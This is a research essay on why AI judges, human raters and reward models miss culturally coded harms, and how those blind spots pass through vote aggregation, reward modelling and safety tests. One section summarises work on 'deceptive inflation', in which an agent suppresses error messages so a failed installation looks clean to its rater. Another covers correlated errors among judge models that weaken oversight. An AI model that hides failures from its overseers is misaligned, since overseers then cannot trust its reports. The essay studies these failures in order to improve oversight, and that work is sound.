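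This is good evidence that judges have improved at recognizing whether a model has helped with a plainly harmful request, but weaker evidence that they can recognize harm that depends on cultural context. The two main evaluators co-wrote the paper. Native speakers evaluated the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages. When a judge agrees with an evaluator reading a translation, both may have missed what the translation left out, just as a reader of Facebook's translation from Burmese saw only a remark about a rainbow. Agreement among three judge models has the same limit as agreement between the two Chicago students, because models trained on similar text may share gaps.

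GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and the guard models in the October test were small and cheap by comparison. Current frontier judges probably make fewer mistakes than any of the systems described here. But they may not have closed the gap between languages, since the larger guard models were much better than the smaller ones on average but not much better in Arabic.

### Averages and gaps

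Many of these studies report a single figure for each judge across all languages, which can hide a serious failure in one of them. PolyGuard missed an average of 7.9% of the implicit hate across the 11 languages, but 40% in romanized Hindi. Zhang and colleagues' sample of 300 answers had only 30 in each language, so a judge could have failed badly in one language and still had a high overall kappa.

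Looking at only one kind of error can be just as misleading. All three guard models raised fewer false alarms in romanized Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed much of the hate aimed at Hindi speakers. Someone who checked only for false alarms would have concluded that Hindi speakers were treated most fairly.

The obvious remedy is to report the gap between the best and worst languages, but that figure has a problem of its own. Suppose a judge misses exactly 10% of harms in each of ten languages, and researchers test it on 100 harmful posts per language. By luck it will miss more than ten posts in some languages and fewer in others. The gap compares the unluckiest language with the luckiest, so it will almost always be well above zero. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the average size of this false gap, in percentage points, from simulations:

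| Harmful posts per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Adding languages makes the false gap larger, because there are more chances for an extreme result. The usual way to estimate a margin of error, repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, when the true gap was 10 points, the 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

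A better method is to work out how large a gap chance alone would produce. Researchers can shuffle the judge's hits and misses among the languages at random, calculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real gap is much larger than the shuffled ones, the judge's accuracy probably differs between languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. The chance figure is so high partly because the 140 or so hateful sentences in each language came from only about 20 templates, and the judge tends to catch or miss sentences from the same template together. The model's gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, no larger than chance would produce.

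In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali, but sampling error could explain that gap because each language had only about 250 labeled answers. A rough calculation suggests that, with samples of that size, a judge equally good in all 12 languages would show a gap of about 0.13 between its highest and lowest kappa, slightly more than the actual 0.12. GPT-4o may still judge Nepali less well, but these figures don't establish that.

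The gap in the exercise on agents is more convincing. If the larger judge had disagreed with people at the same rate in all nine languages, chance alone would have produced a gap of about 10 points with 156 tasks per language. The actual gap was 21 points. Some of it may still come from the annotators, since the judge was compared with different people in each language.

Tests large enough to avoid this problem require a lot of labeling. According to the October paper, if a system's usual error rate is 10%, researchers need about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language where the rate is 20%. To detect a rate of 15%, they need about 800. To measure how often a system misses harm, all of those cases must be harmful. If one post in 20 is harmful, community readers would have to label about 4,000 posts in each language to find 200.

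## Cultural errors that judge models miss and local readers notice

Most of those tests used crimes or open hatred, which look much the same in many countries. A text is harder for a model to judge when every statement in it is roughly true but a local reader still finds something wrong with it.

### Thin and thick errors

Anthropologists distinguish between thin and thick description, terms they took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that an eyelid closed, while a thick description explains what the wink meant, such as a flirtation, a signal between conspirators or a parody of someone else's wink. Clifford Geertz made the idea central to anthropology, and *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites his example of the Balinese cockfight, where the betting makes no economic sense to an observer who doesn't understand its cultural logic. Similarly, "spots" is an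 accurate but thin translation of "madoadoa".

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to AI-generated images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to write prompts about their own cultures, comment on the resulting images and discuss them in workshops. The participants found five kinds of fault. An image could be incorrect, such as by giving Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower the wrong shape. It could leave out something expected, as when pictures of Sri Lanka never showed a beach. It could blur the differences between neighboring groups, such as their styles of sari. Its parts could clash, as in a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. Or it could have an unwelcome connotation, as when participants in Pakistan complained that all the men had beards.

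Only the first kind is easy to check against a photograph. For the others, participants often struggled to explain what was wrong and said things like "there's a vibe". They also expected outsiders to mistake harmful stereotypes for accurate portrayals.

*JuICE* (2026), a test by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, adapts these categories to text. One story describes the scent of jasmine as "typically a harbinger of peace", but people in Indonesia, especially in Java, associate a sudden smell of jasmine with funerals and spirits. Another story, set in Bangladesh, puts its character in a coffee shop. This is not a factual error, since Bangladesh has coffee shops, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

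Failures of fit like these count as thick errors, and mistakes of language or fact count as thin ones. Most errors of both kinds do no serious harm, but a few come closer to it. An American story remarks that a Black man with a voice roughened by factory noise "didn't seem like the obvious choice for a tutor". A Korean text suggests, under the heading "inclusion", that students in wheelchairs could simply "pass".

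Errors about harmless material are still relevant, because noticing them takes some of the same steps as recognizing a coded threat. The reader has to know what jasmine or "spots" brings to mind locally and notice when something is absent, like the army in the Knin cartoon. A judge that often fails at this with harmless material may well fail with harmful material. But the dataset doesn't test whether a judge can tell whom a text would hurt, so its error rates don't measure how often a judge misses harm. A model could find a notorious slur easier to interpret than the smell of jasmine, because news reports and court records explain the slur, but it could find a new code harder, since people who want to evade moderators will avoid terms that anyone has explained.

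### How the researchers collected the errors

The prompts asked for stories, creative ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Three language models answered in English and, for the Asian countries, also in the main national language, producing 1,050 responses in total. Another model then corrected the grammar so that grammatical errors would not obscure the cultural ones.

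The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. In the first stage, two of these annotators and two judge models (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) separately read each response, marked any passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. In the second stage, each annotator checked the errors the other had found, and both checked the errors the models had found. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, about 40% of them thick.

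Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors the human annotators found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT found. But the annotators marked an average of only 2.3 errors per response in the first stage, compared with Gemini's 4.9, so Gemini probably found at least as many thick errors as they did. The final dataset has about seven errors per response, so a native speaker reading alone would have missed most of them.

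The annotators accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that the models found, depending on the model and setting, but only 64% to 87% of those that a fellow annotator found. The models may have picked errors that were easier to verify, or they may have explained them more persuasively. If persuasion played a part, some of the 7,470 errors would not have bothered a local reader who had not seen a model's explanation.

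### What the judges caught

The researchers then tested ten judge models on the finished dataset. A judge's mark counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a passage in the dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with an F1 of 0.51. It caught 55% of the errors, and 46% of its marks were correct. GPT-5.5 was second at 0.50. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

Recall depended heavily on the type of error. These are the ranges for the six best judges:

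| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| False cultural fact (thin) | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong specificity (thick) | Treating all religious activity in Indonesia as Islamic | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | Jasmine as a sign of peace | 25–55% |
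| Missing context (thick) | Omitting Confucianism and Catholicism from a list of Indonesia's minority religions | 19–31% |

Even the best judge missed more than two-thirds of the errors of omitted context. This weakness may extend beyond culture. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that was told in its prompt to check for missing warnings but still overlooked them, for example in an answer that confidently predicted someone's credit score. That judge was better at recognizing appropriate content than at noticing omissions.

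A cautious judge can look better than it is. In a second test, judges decided whether individual sentences contained an error. When Claude Opus 4.7 flagged a sentence, it was right 77% of the time, the highest rate among the ten judges, but it caught only 24% of the faulty sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 53%. Both were 85% accurate overall because most sentences had no errors. Based on the published figures, a judge that approved every sentence would have been about 82% accurate.

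Recall is probably the more reliable measure here. The dataset leaves out errors that only one annotator recognized, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been real errors. This exclusion may also have removed many of the subtlest errors. In the American responses, annotators rejected 36% of the errors that their fellow annotators had found.

The annotators also came mainly from universities and an online recruitment service. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older or less educated readers might have noticed other things.

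Models also helped build the dataset, which complicates the comparison between judges. Gemini 3 Pro found many of the errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the explanations and sorted the errors into types, so the Gemini judges may have had an advantage. The sorting was only moderately reliable, with a kappa of 0.56 between the model and people, though two people sorting the same errors agreed little more, at 0.59. The boundary between thin and thick is also blurred, since anyone could look up which religions Indonesia recognizes.

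### The same gap in English

Judges are often less accurate in languages with less training data, but they also miss thick errors in English texts about the United States, so language can't be the whole explanation. About 70% of the errors that people found in these texts were thick, the highest share of the seven country-language combinations. The average F1 of 14 models was also lowest for these texts, at 0.21, compared with 0.42 for Bengali texts about Bangladesh.

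The Bengali texts contained many mistakes in the language itself, which are easier to catch, so this result doesn't mean that the judges understood Bangladesh better than America. It is fairer to compare thick and thin errors within each combination. In all seven combinations, judges on average caught a smaller share of the thick errors. The gaps were modest, at 3 to 10 percentage points, partly because the average includes weak judges that missed many errors of both kinds.

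Language still seems to matter. In texts about Indonesia, average recall on thick errors was 7 points higher in English than in Indonesian, although the errors may not have been equally difficult. Models built for a particular region did not solve the problem. In Korean, EXAONE 4.5, a South Korean model with 33 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.24, while Gemma 4, a general-purpose model of about the same size, had 0.40.

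*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on eight countries, holding the language constant by using only English. The models chose the reply whose tone best suited a conversation in each country, such as how proudly to describe a personal success. Average accuracy ranged from 64% for America to 49% for India. The test was small, with 48 conversations and three annotators per country, and it accepted a range of replies. In the researchers' example, three of the five options counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 60%. The difference between countries is suggestive, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the models understood any of them.

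### Checking facts and norms

An alternative to asking a judge for its opinion is to check each cultural claim against a reference source. *JuICE* used a model to extract the claims that a text implied. For example, a sentence about a mother making paratha and lentil soup yielded the claim that paratha is a common breakfast in Bangladesh. The model then looked for support and treated any unsupported claim as an error.

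Checking claims against Wikipedia gave an F1 of only 0.20, and checking them against Google Search gave 0.12, both lower than the scores of all ten judges. The method found no support in Wikipedia for 11,052 of the 15,134 claims, often because there was no relevant entry, so it raised many false alarms. With Google Search, it found support for most of the claims, including many in passages that annotators had marked as wrong.

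One such passage concerned "han", a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow. The search confirmed that definition. But the response had used the word specifically for mourning the dead, while Korean readers understand it as a much broader historical feeling. A better search engine would not have caught this mistake, because the definition it was checking was correct.

Checking a text against a list of norms has a similar weakness. The researchers checked whether 210 responses agreed with the cultural norms behind their prompts, which came from a collection called CultureBank. The 98 that agreed still averaged 6.1 errors each, compared with 8.6 for the others. In one of the 98, a model wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The claim passed because it loosely matched a norm about sweet garlic bread, but Korean annotators did not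 recognize any such dessert.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A judge model that overlooks the jasmine may lack information about what the scent means in Indonesia, and would then need to be given it. If the model has the information but doesn't use it while reading, a better prompt might be enough.

*JuICE* tested prompts on Gemma 4, the best of the open models. Adding definitions and examples of each error type raised its recall by 6.8 points on thick errors and 4.5 points on thin ones, but overall precision fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 barely changed. When all the examples were of thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Such examples may have narrowed the judge's search, which is a risk for any company that illustrates its guidelines with clear, easily verified cases.

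The definitions contain no facts about any country, so if they help a judge find an error, the judge must already have had the necessary knowledge. Definitions alone raised Gemma's overall recall from 34% to 37%, and definitions with examples raised it to 39%. The effect was larger for two Gemini models, which gained averages of 12 and 10 points on thick cultural errors across the kinds of guidance, although their F1 scores fell slightly.

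The longer prompts may instead have simply made the judges less cautious. The published figures imply that Gemma marked roughly 30% more passages with full guidance, and that only about a quarter of the additional marks were correct. The results also varied between runs, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one category, clashing cultural elements. The experiment is fairly good evidence that judges leave some knowledge unused, but it doesn't show how much. Even with full guidance, Gemma missed about 60% of the errors, and the experiment can't show which of these Gemma lacked the knowledge to recognize and which it would have caught with a different prompt.

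There is stronger evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have when they answer questions. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations containing hints about the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. With two hints, the models almost always identified the country, yet they often answered in the wrong units, such as Fahrenheit for a French user. Telling them to work out the user's background first largely closed the gap in the larger models. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from having models explain the culturally specific terms in a sentence before translating it.

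*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models know about taboos with how they behave. In China, for instance, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked about each taboo directly, then hid it in an innocent-looking request. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, recognized the taboo but violated it in 68% of English cases, and recognized and respected it in 27%. These figures probably overstate how many taboos it recognized, because it answered only 76% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly and guessing would have scored about half. Even so, ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the violations.

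Wrong answers alone can't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or ignored it, so *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the models. The researchers asked for advice about situations in 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present, where the documented custom is to open it later. One version of the prompt falsely stated that people there open gifts immediately. On a sample of 400 situations, Llama 3.1 gave advice that fitted the real custom 59% of the time when the prompt named only the country, and 18% when it also contained a false statement. When the researchers blocked the model's internal access to that statement while it composed its answer, the figure returned to 58%. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, which indicates that both models still had the knowledge but the false statement had overridden it.

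A judge may be in a similar position when it reads a text that states its claims confidently. The story about jasmine presents the scent as a sign of peace, and the judge may accept this even if it would have mentioned funerals when asked directly. This is conjecture, because Arif and colleagues tested models on giving advice, not on judging texts. An easy check would be to ask a judge what the smell of jasmine suggests in Indonesia without showing it the story. If it mentions funerals or spirits but then approves the story, it failed to use knowledge it had.

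The models probably lack some of the relevant knowledge. The three that Arif and colleagues tested still gave advice that did not fully fit the documented custom in 25% to 42% of all cases when given only the country's name. They did better when choosing between two answers than when writing their own, so a multiple-choice quiz would overestimate how much a judge model detects unprompted.

In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to detect cultural errors. The best one classified 80% of texts correctly in a test where guessing would score 50%, and beat GPT-5 by more than 10%. But the errors it was trained and tested on were mostly wrong quiz answers, such as naming Christmas as China's most important family holiday, or mistakes that another model had inserted. The result shows that training helps models detect thin errors, but it is weaker evidence for errors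 like the jasmine example.

### Tests on more serious harms

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on cultural mistakes with higher stakes. For each of ten countries, native speakers selected 20 sensitivities, including funeral customs, religious food rules and laws against blasphemy or insulting a monarch. The researchers hid each sensitivity in five ordinary requests. In a Turkish example, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. A model succeeds if it points out the problem without being asked.

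The researchers also tested whether the models resisted attempts to extract harmful help, such as instructions for a housing fraud specific to South Korea. Models that resisted well did not always notice the cultural problems. A company therefore can't assume that a model that does well on ordinary safety tests will recognize a local taboo.

GPT-5.2, which judged the answers, agreed with human annotators on 88% of 350 sampled cultural cases (kappa 0.75). This is much better than the judges' performance on jasmine and tea stalls, but the task was easier because native speakers had already identified the sensitivity in each request. The judge only had to decide whether the answer acknowledged it. An overseer who encounters "madoadoa" in a new speech has to recognize the sensitivity without that help.

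*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict if people from different cultural groups would rate an item as unsafe. It used three datasets, one of them on hate speech. The models struggled, and the paper cautions against replacing human safety judgments with model predictions. Part of the difficulty may lie in predicting values rather than recognizing meanings.

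A more direct test would give judges real coded threats mixed with harmless uses of the same words, and ask what each text means before asking whether it is safe. Community readers would answer the same questions without seeing the judges' explanations. The test would also need newer judges than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since more capable models are now available.

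## How missed harms pass from labels into a trained model

A rater who misses a threat during training can affect what the model writes for everyone, whereas a moderator who misses one leaves up a single post. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a rally speech for a candidate in Eldoret, and the model might write two drafts. Draft A is lively and full of local idiom, and it includes a call for the crowd to get rid of the "madoadoa". Draft B is harmless but duller. A rater who has never heard of the evictions will probably prefer A.

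The developer may combine that verdict with other raters' verdicts before training the reward model, which learns to predict raters' picks. The developer then optimizes the chatbot and tests it for safety. Most published studies cover one or two of these steps, so tracing the complete path requires combining several studies.

### Combining raters' verdicts

If several raters check draft A for harm and each independently notices the threat with probability 0.2, a majority of three will notice it with probability

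3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. For a majority of five the figure is 5.8%. Adding raters makes it less likely that the final label records the threat.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries whose members judge independently and decide by majority vote. If each member is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more reliable than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, enlarging the jury makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

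Whether a majority vote catches coded threats depends on each rater's chance of recognizing one, which can be low even if the rater is right about most posts. Suppose 5% of posts contain a coded threat, and each rater notices 20% of these and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. A single rater is then right about 91% of all posts, and a majority of five about 95%. But recall, the share of coded threats caught, falls from 20% to about 6%, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the extra raters were worth paying for.

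The developer could instead flag a post whenever any of the five raters objects. This would catch 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the threats, but raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 23%. In 1,000 posts, the developer would catch about 34 of the 50 threats and wrongly flag about 215 harmless posts.

Even the 67% holds only if the raters' errors are independent. Raters from the same city with the same training may all know a word or all miss it, much as the two Chicago students both overlooked the hand signs. If one such group in five knows "madoadoa", five raters from a single group will catch the threat only 20% of the time, the same as one rater.

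Another option is to keep every rating and train on all of them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. They combined the ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. The average reductions in toxicity were:

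| How the researchers combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last method may have done badly because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left little to train on. Comparing averaging with taking one rater's rating is fairer, because both leave one label per answer. Averaging did much better, so the other raters' views evidently contained useful information, and majority voting lost most of it. However, these raters probably differed more in sensitivity than in knowledge. The experiment shows that how ratings are combined affects the trained model, but it doesn't show how much cultural harm a vote would hide.

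### What the reward model learns

Developers usually interpret raters' choices between two answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the two answers have values r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the values are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. Training starts from the raters' choices and searches for the values that best explain them.

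Suppose draft A has a usefulness of 1.0 and a harm that lowers its true value to 0.5, while draft B has a usefulness of 0.8 and no harm. Raters who miss the harm compare 1.0 with 0.8 and prefer A 55% of the time. Raters who see it compare 0.5 with 0.8 and prefer A 43% of the time. B wins overall only if more than about 40% of raters see the harm. If only 20% see it, A wins 52.5% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns that A is better by about 0.1 when it is worse by 0.3. More comparisons from the same raters would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

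When the harm is more serious, B can win with fewer informed raters. If the threat lowers A's value by 5 instead of 0.5 for raters who recognize it, they will almost never choose A, and one informed rater in ten is enough for B to win. But a pool with no informed raters would still favor A, however serious the threat.

Reward models can also learn the wrong criteria from correct choices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on ten cultures by having them pick the one suitable answer out of four. The best averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then changed the central cultural concept in some answers, which should change the score. In other versions, they rephrased the answer, changed its language or removed the name of the culture, which should have little effect.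 The best reward models responded mainly to the changed concept, while weaker ones responded more to the superficial changes. A weak reward model might therefore give draft A a high score because it sounds Kenyan.

All the reward models did well on the safety part of the test, which is evidence against a general failure to detect harm in other cultures. But the prompts for that part came from collections of toxic text in many languages, so it may mostly have tested whether the models could detect open hostility.

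### How optimization spreads the harm

A chatbot can learn to make coded threats if they tend to come with something raters like, even if no rater ever rewarded a threat as such. In this case, raters like lively local language, which a model might have learned from real rally speeches that included threats.

Suppose one draft speech in ten is lively, and a fifth of the lively drafts contain a coded threat, while dull drafts never do. Then 2% of all drafts contain a threat. If the chatbot writes 16 drafts for each request, at least one is lively 81% of the time. The reward model gives lively writing higher scores and doesn't detect threats, so when it picks the best draft, about 16% of the chosen drafts contain a threat, eight times the original rate. Training the chatbot until it always writes lively speeches would raise the figure to 20%. A harm unrelated to anything raters liked would have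 stayed at 2%.

Developers usually penalize the chatbot for straying too far from its original behavior. The penalty limits the increase, but it doesn't help the chatbot tell a lively speech from a dangerous one.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reward model's cultural weaknesses carry over to the model it trains. They trained the same chatbot with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on the cultural test accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the resulting chatbots did on cultural tasks, while scores on a general multilingual test accounted for less than 10%. This is only a correlation, since the reward models differed in many ways. But if the better ones had simply been better at everything, the general test should have predicted the results too. The cultural tasks measured knowledge and whether answers were suitable, but did not measure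 harm.

### Raters who see only part of what matters

Draft A does well because what raters judge differs from what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this mismatch mathematically. Earlier theory assumed that raters could observe everything relevant. In the new theory, a rater observes only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the option with the higher expected value given that belief. The paper proves that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, training on unlimited comparisons favors whatever looks best to the rater, which may not be what is best.

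Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves a clean log. If the rater doesn't suspect this, training rewards the trick. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the trained model looks better by making the rater overestimate it. They also describe overjustification, in which a model does worse work to correct a rater's underestimate of it. Their example is an agent that prints a long, annoying log because the rater would otherwise assume it had skipped a step. They prove that when training on partial observations fails to produce the best behavior, at least one of these problems must occur.

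A rater in Toronto can read every word of draft A, but she can't observe how a crowd in Eldoret would understand it. She values the draft at 1.0 when its true value is 0.5, and a model that learns to write such drafts meets the definition of deceptive inflation, even without any intent to hide anything. Overjustification could also occur. If raters kept mistaking the Korean remark about "pro-Japanese collaborators" for hate speech, a model might learn to surround it with explanations that no Korean reader needs. Both applications are extrapolations, since Lang and colleagues' examples involve software.

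A developer who knows exactly what the rater believes can sometimes correct for her ignorance afterward, but Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can leave her real preferences undetermined. The rater in Toronto may detest ethnic threats, but if it never occurs to her that a remark about spots could be one, she will make the same choices however much she detests them. A developer therefore can't work out from those choices how she would have judged draft A with the relevant knowledge.

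Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations. Standard training never found the best behavior, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of them. They attribute one of these successes to luck.

### Whether a stronger model corrects its overseers

The raters' ignorance would matter less if the chatbot used its own knowledge of the 1992 evictions to see past their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this idea at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

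(larger model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (larger model with correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, and the larger one scores 75% when trained on weak labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the larger model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

On 22 language tasks, the largest models typically recovered about half. The share rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the larger model's own confident answers. But larger models trained as reward models usually recovered only about 10%.

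The models in these experiments are out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the question of which mistakes a strong model copies still matters. The larger models agreed with their overseers more often than the overseers were right, so they had copied some errors. The largest of them copied fewer than the smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues' initial experiments also suggested that errors do less damage if they are hard to imitate.

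Cultural errors are probably easy for a model to imitate because they are consistent. Two groups of raters could each catch 20% of threats for different reasons. One group misses the rest at random because its raters are tired. A model trained on its labels can learn that people flag threatening sentences 20% of the time and harmless ones only 5% of the time, so the developer can lower the threshold to catch more threats. The other group catches every explicit threat and misses every coded one. A model trained on its labels would learn the simple rule that coded threats are harmless, and the developer couldn't correct that by changing the threshold.

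Later theory supports this distinction. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that when weak labels are biased, briefly training a strong model on them does not generally lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a student model inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the others. In one of their examples, the overseers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends entirely on whether the student can represent the overseers' largest error.

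A large language model can represent the idea that "spots" means spots, so on this account it could inherit the error. But Li and Cai's proofs cover only linear learners, which are much simpler than a chatbot. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) has a more hopeful result. A strong model can correct certain errors even when it overfits its training labels, depending on what the weak and strong models represent internally. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends using a good overseer and limiting training, because a strong model trained too long on weak labels starts to fit their mistakes.

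Li and Cai also show that comparing overseers with one another reveals how their errors differ, but not the error they share. They construct two situations with identical unlabeled evidence but different best choices of overseers, so a method that has no correct labels must go wrong in at least one of them. Correct labels solve the problem, and the number needed depends on how many overseers the developer is choosing among, not on how complex the student is. If this carries over to culture, a modest number of labels from community readers could reveal a shared blind spot that no amount of agreement among outsiders would reveal.

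These experiments and proofs did not use cultural labels, so it is an inference that a chatbot would inherit its raters' cultural blind spots. The inference is fairly strong where the raters all make the same mistake.

### Safety tests with the same blind spots

A safety test is the last chance to catch the problem before release. If 163 of 1,000 speeches contain a coded threat, as in the example with 16 drafts, and five raters from the original pool vote on each speech, the majority vote will catch about nine of the threats. The developer would report that around 1% of speeches are unsafe.

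A judge model might know more than these raters, but it might also have the same gaps as the chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable judge could therefore make fewer errors, but those that remain could be harder to detect by comparing models.

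*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even closer resemblance in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported among human forecasters. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that n similar judges are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

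Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem. If an unlikely event happens, all well-informed forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, and two perfect forecasters would have identical errors. The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness, but they aren't about culture, so they don't show how many cultural gaps models share.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, come closer to showing what happens when one judge oversees both training and testing. Native speakers of eight languages wrote about 7,400 harmful prompts for them and marked each harm as global or local. One local example, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao, an Indigenous group whom the education system has neglected, should not be educated. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose the preferred answers for training and again to count harmful answers afterward. Native speakers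 of six of the languages also judged a sample:

| | GPT-4: harmful | Native speakers: harmful | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Trained to imitate preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Trained by both methods in turn | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

Training by both methods nearly halved the harm by the native speakers' count, so an imperfect judge can still be useful for training. But native speakers found roughly twice as much harm as GPT-4 did at every stage. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high and take it to support their use of GPT-4. If the percentages in each row describe the same answers, however, they imply that GPT-4 caught only about 48% of the harmful answers before training and between 36% and 47% afterward.

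One would expect this slight fall if training had mostly removed the harms that GPT-4 could detect. It is also small enough to be chance, and the harms that survive training may be harder for everyone to recognize. The table doesn't separate local harms from global ones, so it isn't clear how many of the missed harms required local knowledge to recognize.

### Models trained on culturally informed feedback

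Researchers have observed cultural harms mainly at the two ends of this path. Outsiders and judge models miss harms that community readers see, and a judge model can undercount the harm left in a trained model. Only arithmetic, theory and experiments on other subjects support the claims about the steps in between: that voting removes cultural harms from the labels, that optimization multiplies the missed harms, and that strong models inherit their overseers' blind spots. Training models on better-informed feedback and measuring the difference would provide more direct evidence.

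In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated the cultural appropriateness of nine models' answers to questions about topics such as etiquette and proverbs. The researchers then trained four smaller models on the best and worst answers. This training raised Llama 3.1's score on Chinese questions from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, while training on general preference data raised it to 4.2 at most. The advantage was usually smaller in other cases, and on Arabic questions Llama 3.1 did about equally well with one of the general datasets.

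Models that started with little cultural knowledge improved little. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 3.5 to 3.6 on the Chinese questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before this training can help. If so, informed raters can teach a chatbot to use what it knows about "madoadoa", but they may not be able to make up for missing knowledge only by choosing between drafts.

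The comparison is flawed because the general datasets contained different questions as well as preferences from different raters. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on cultural questions, which any raters could have provided.

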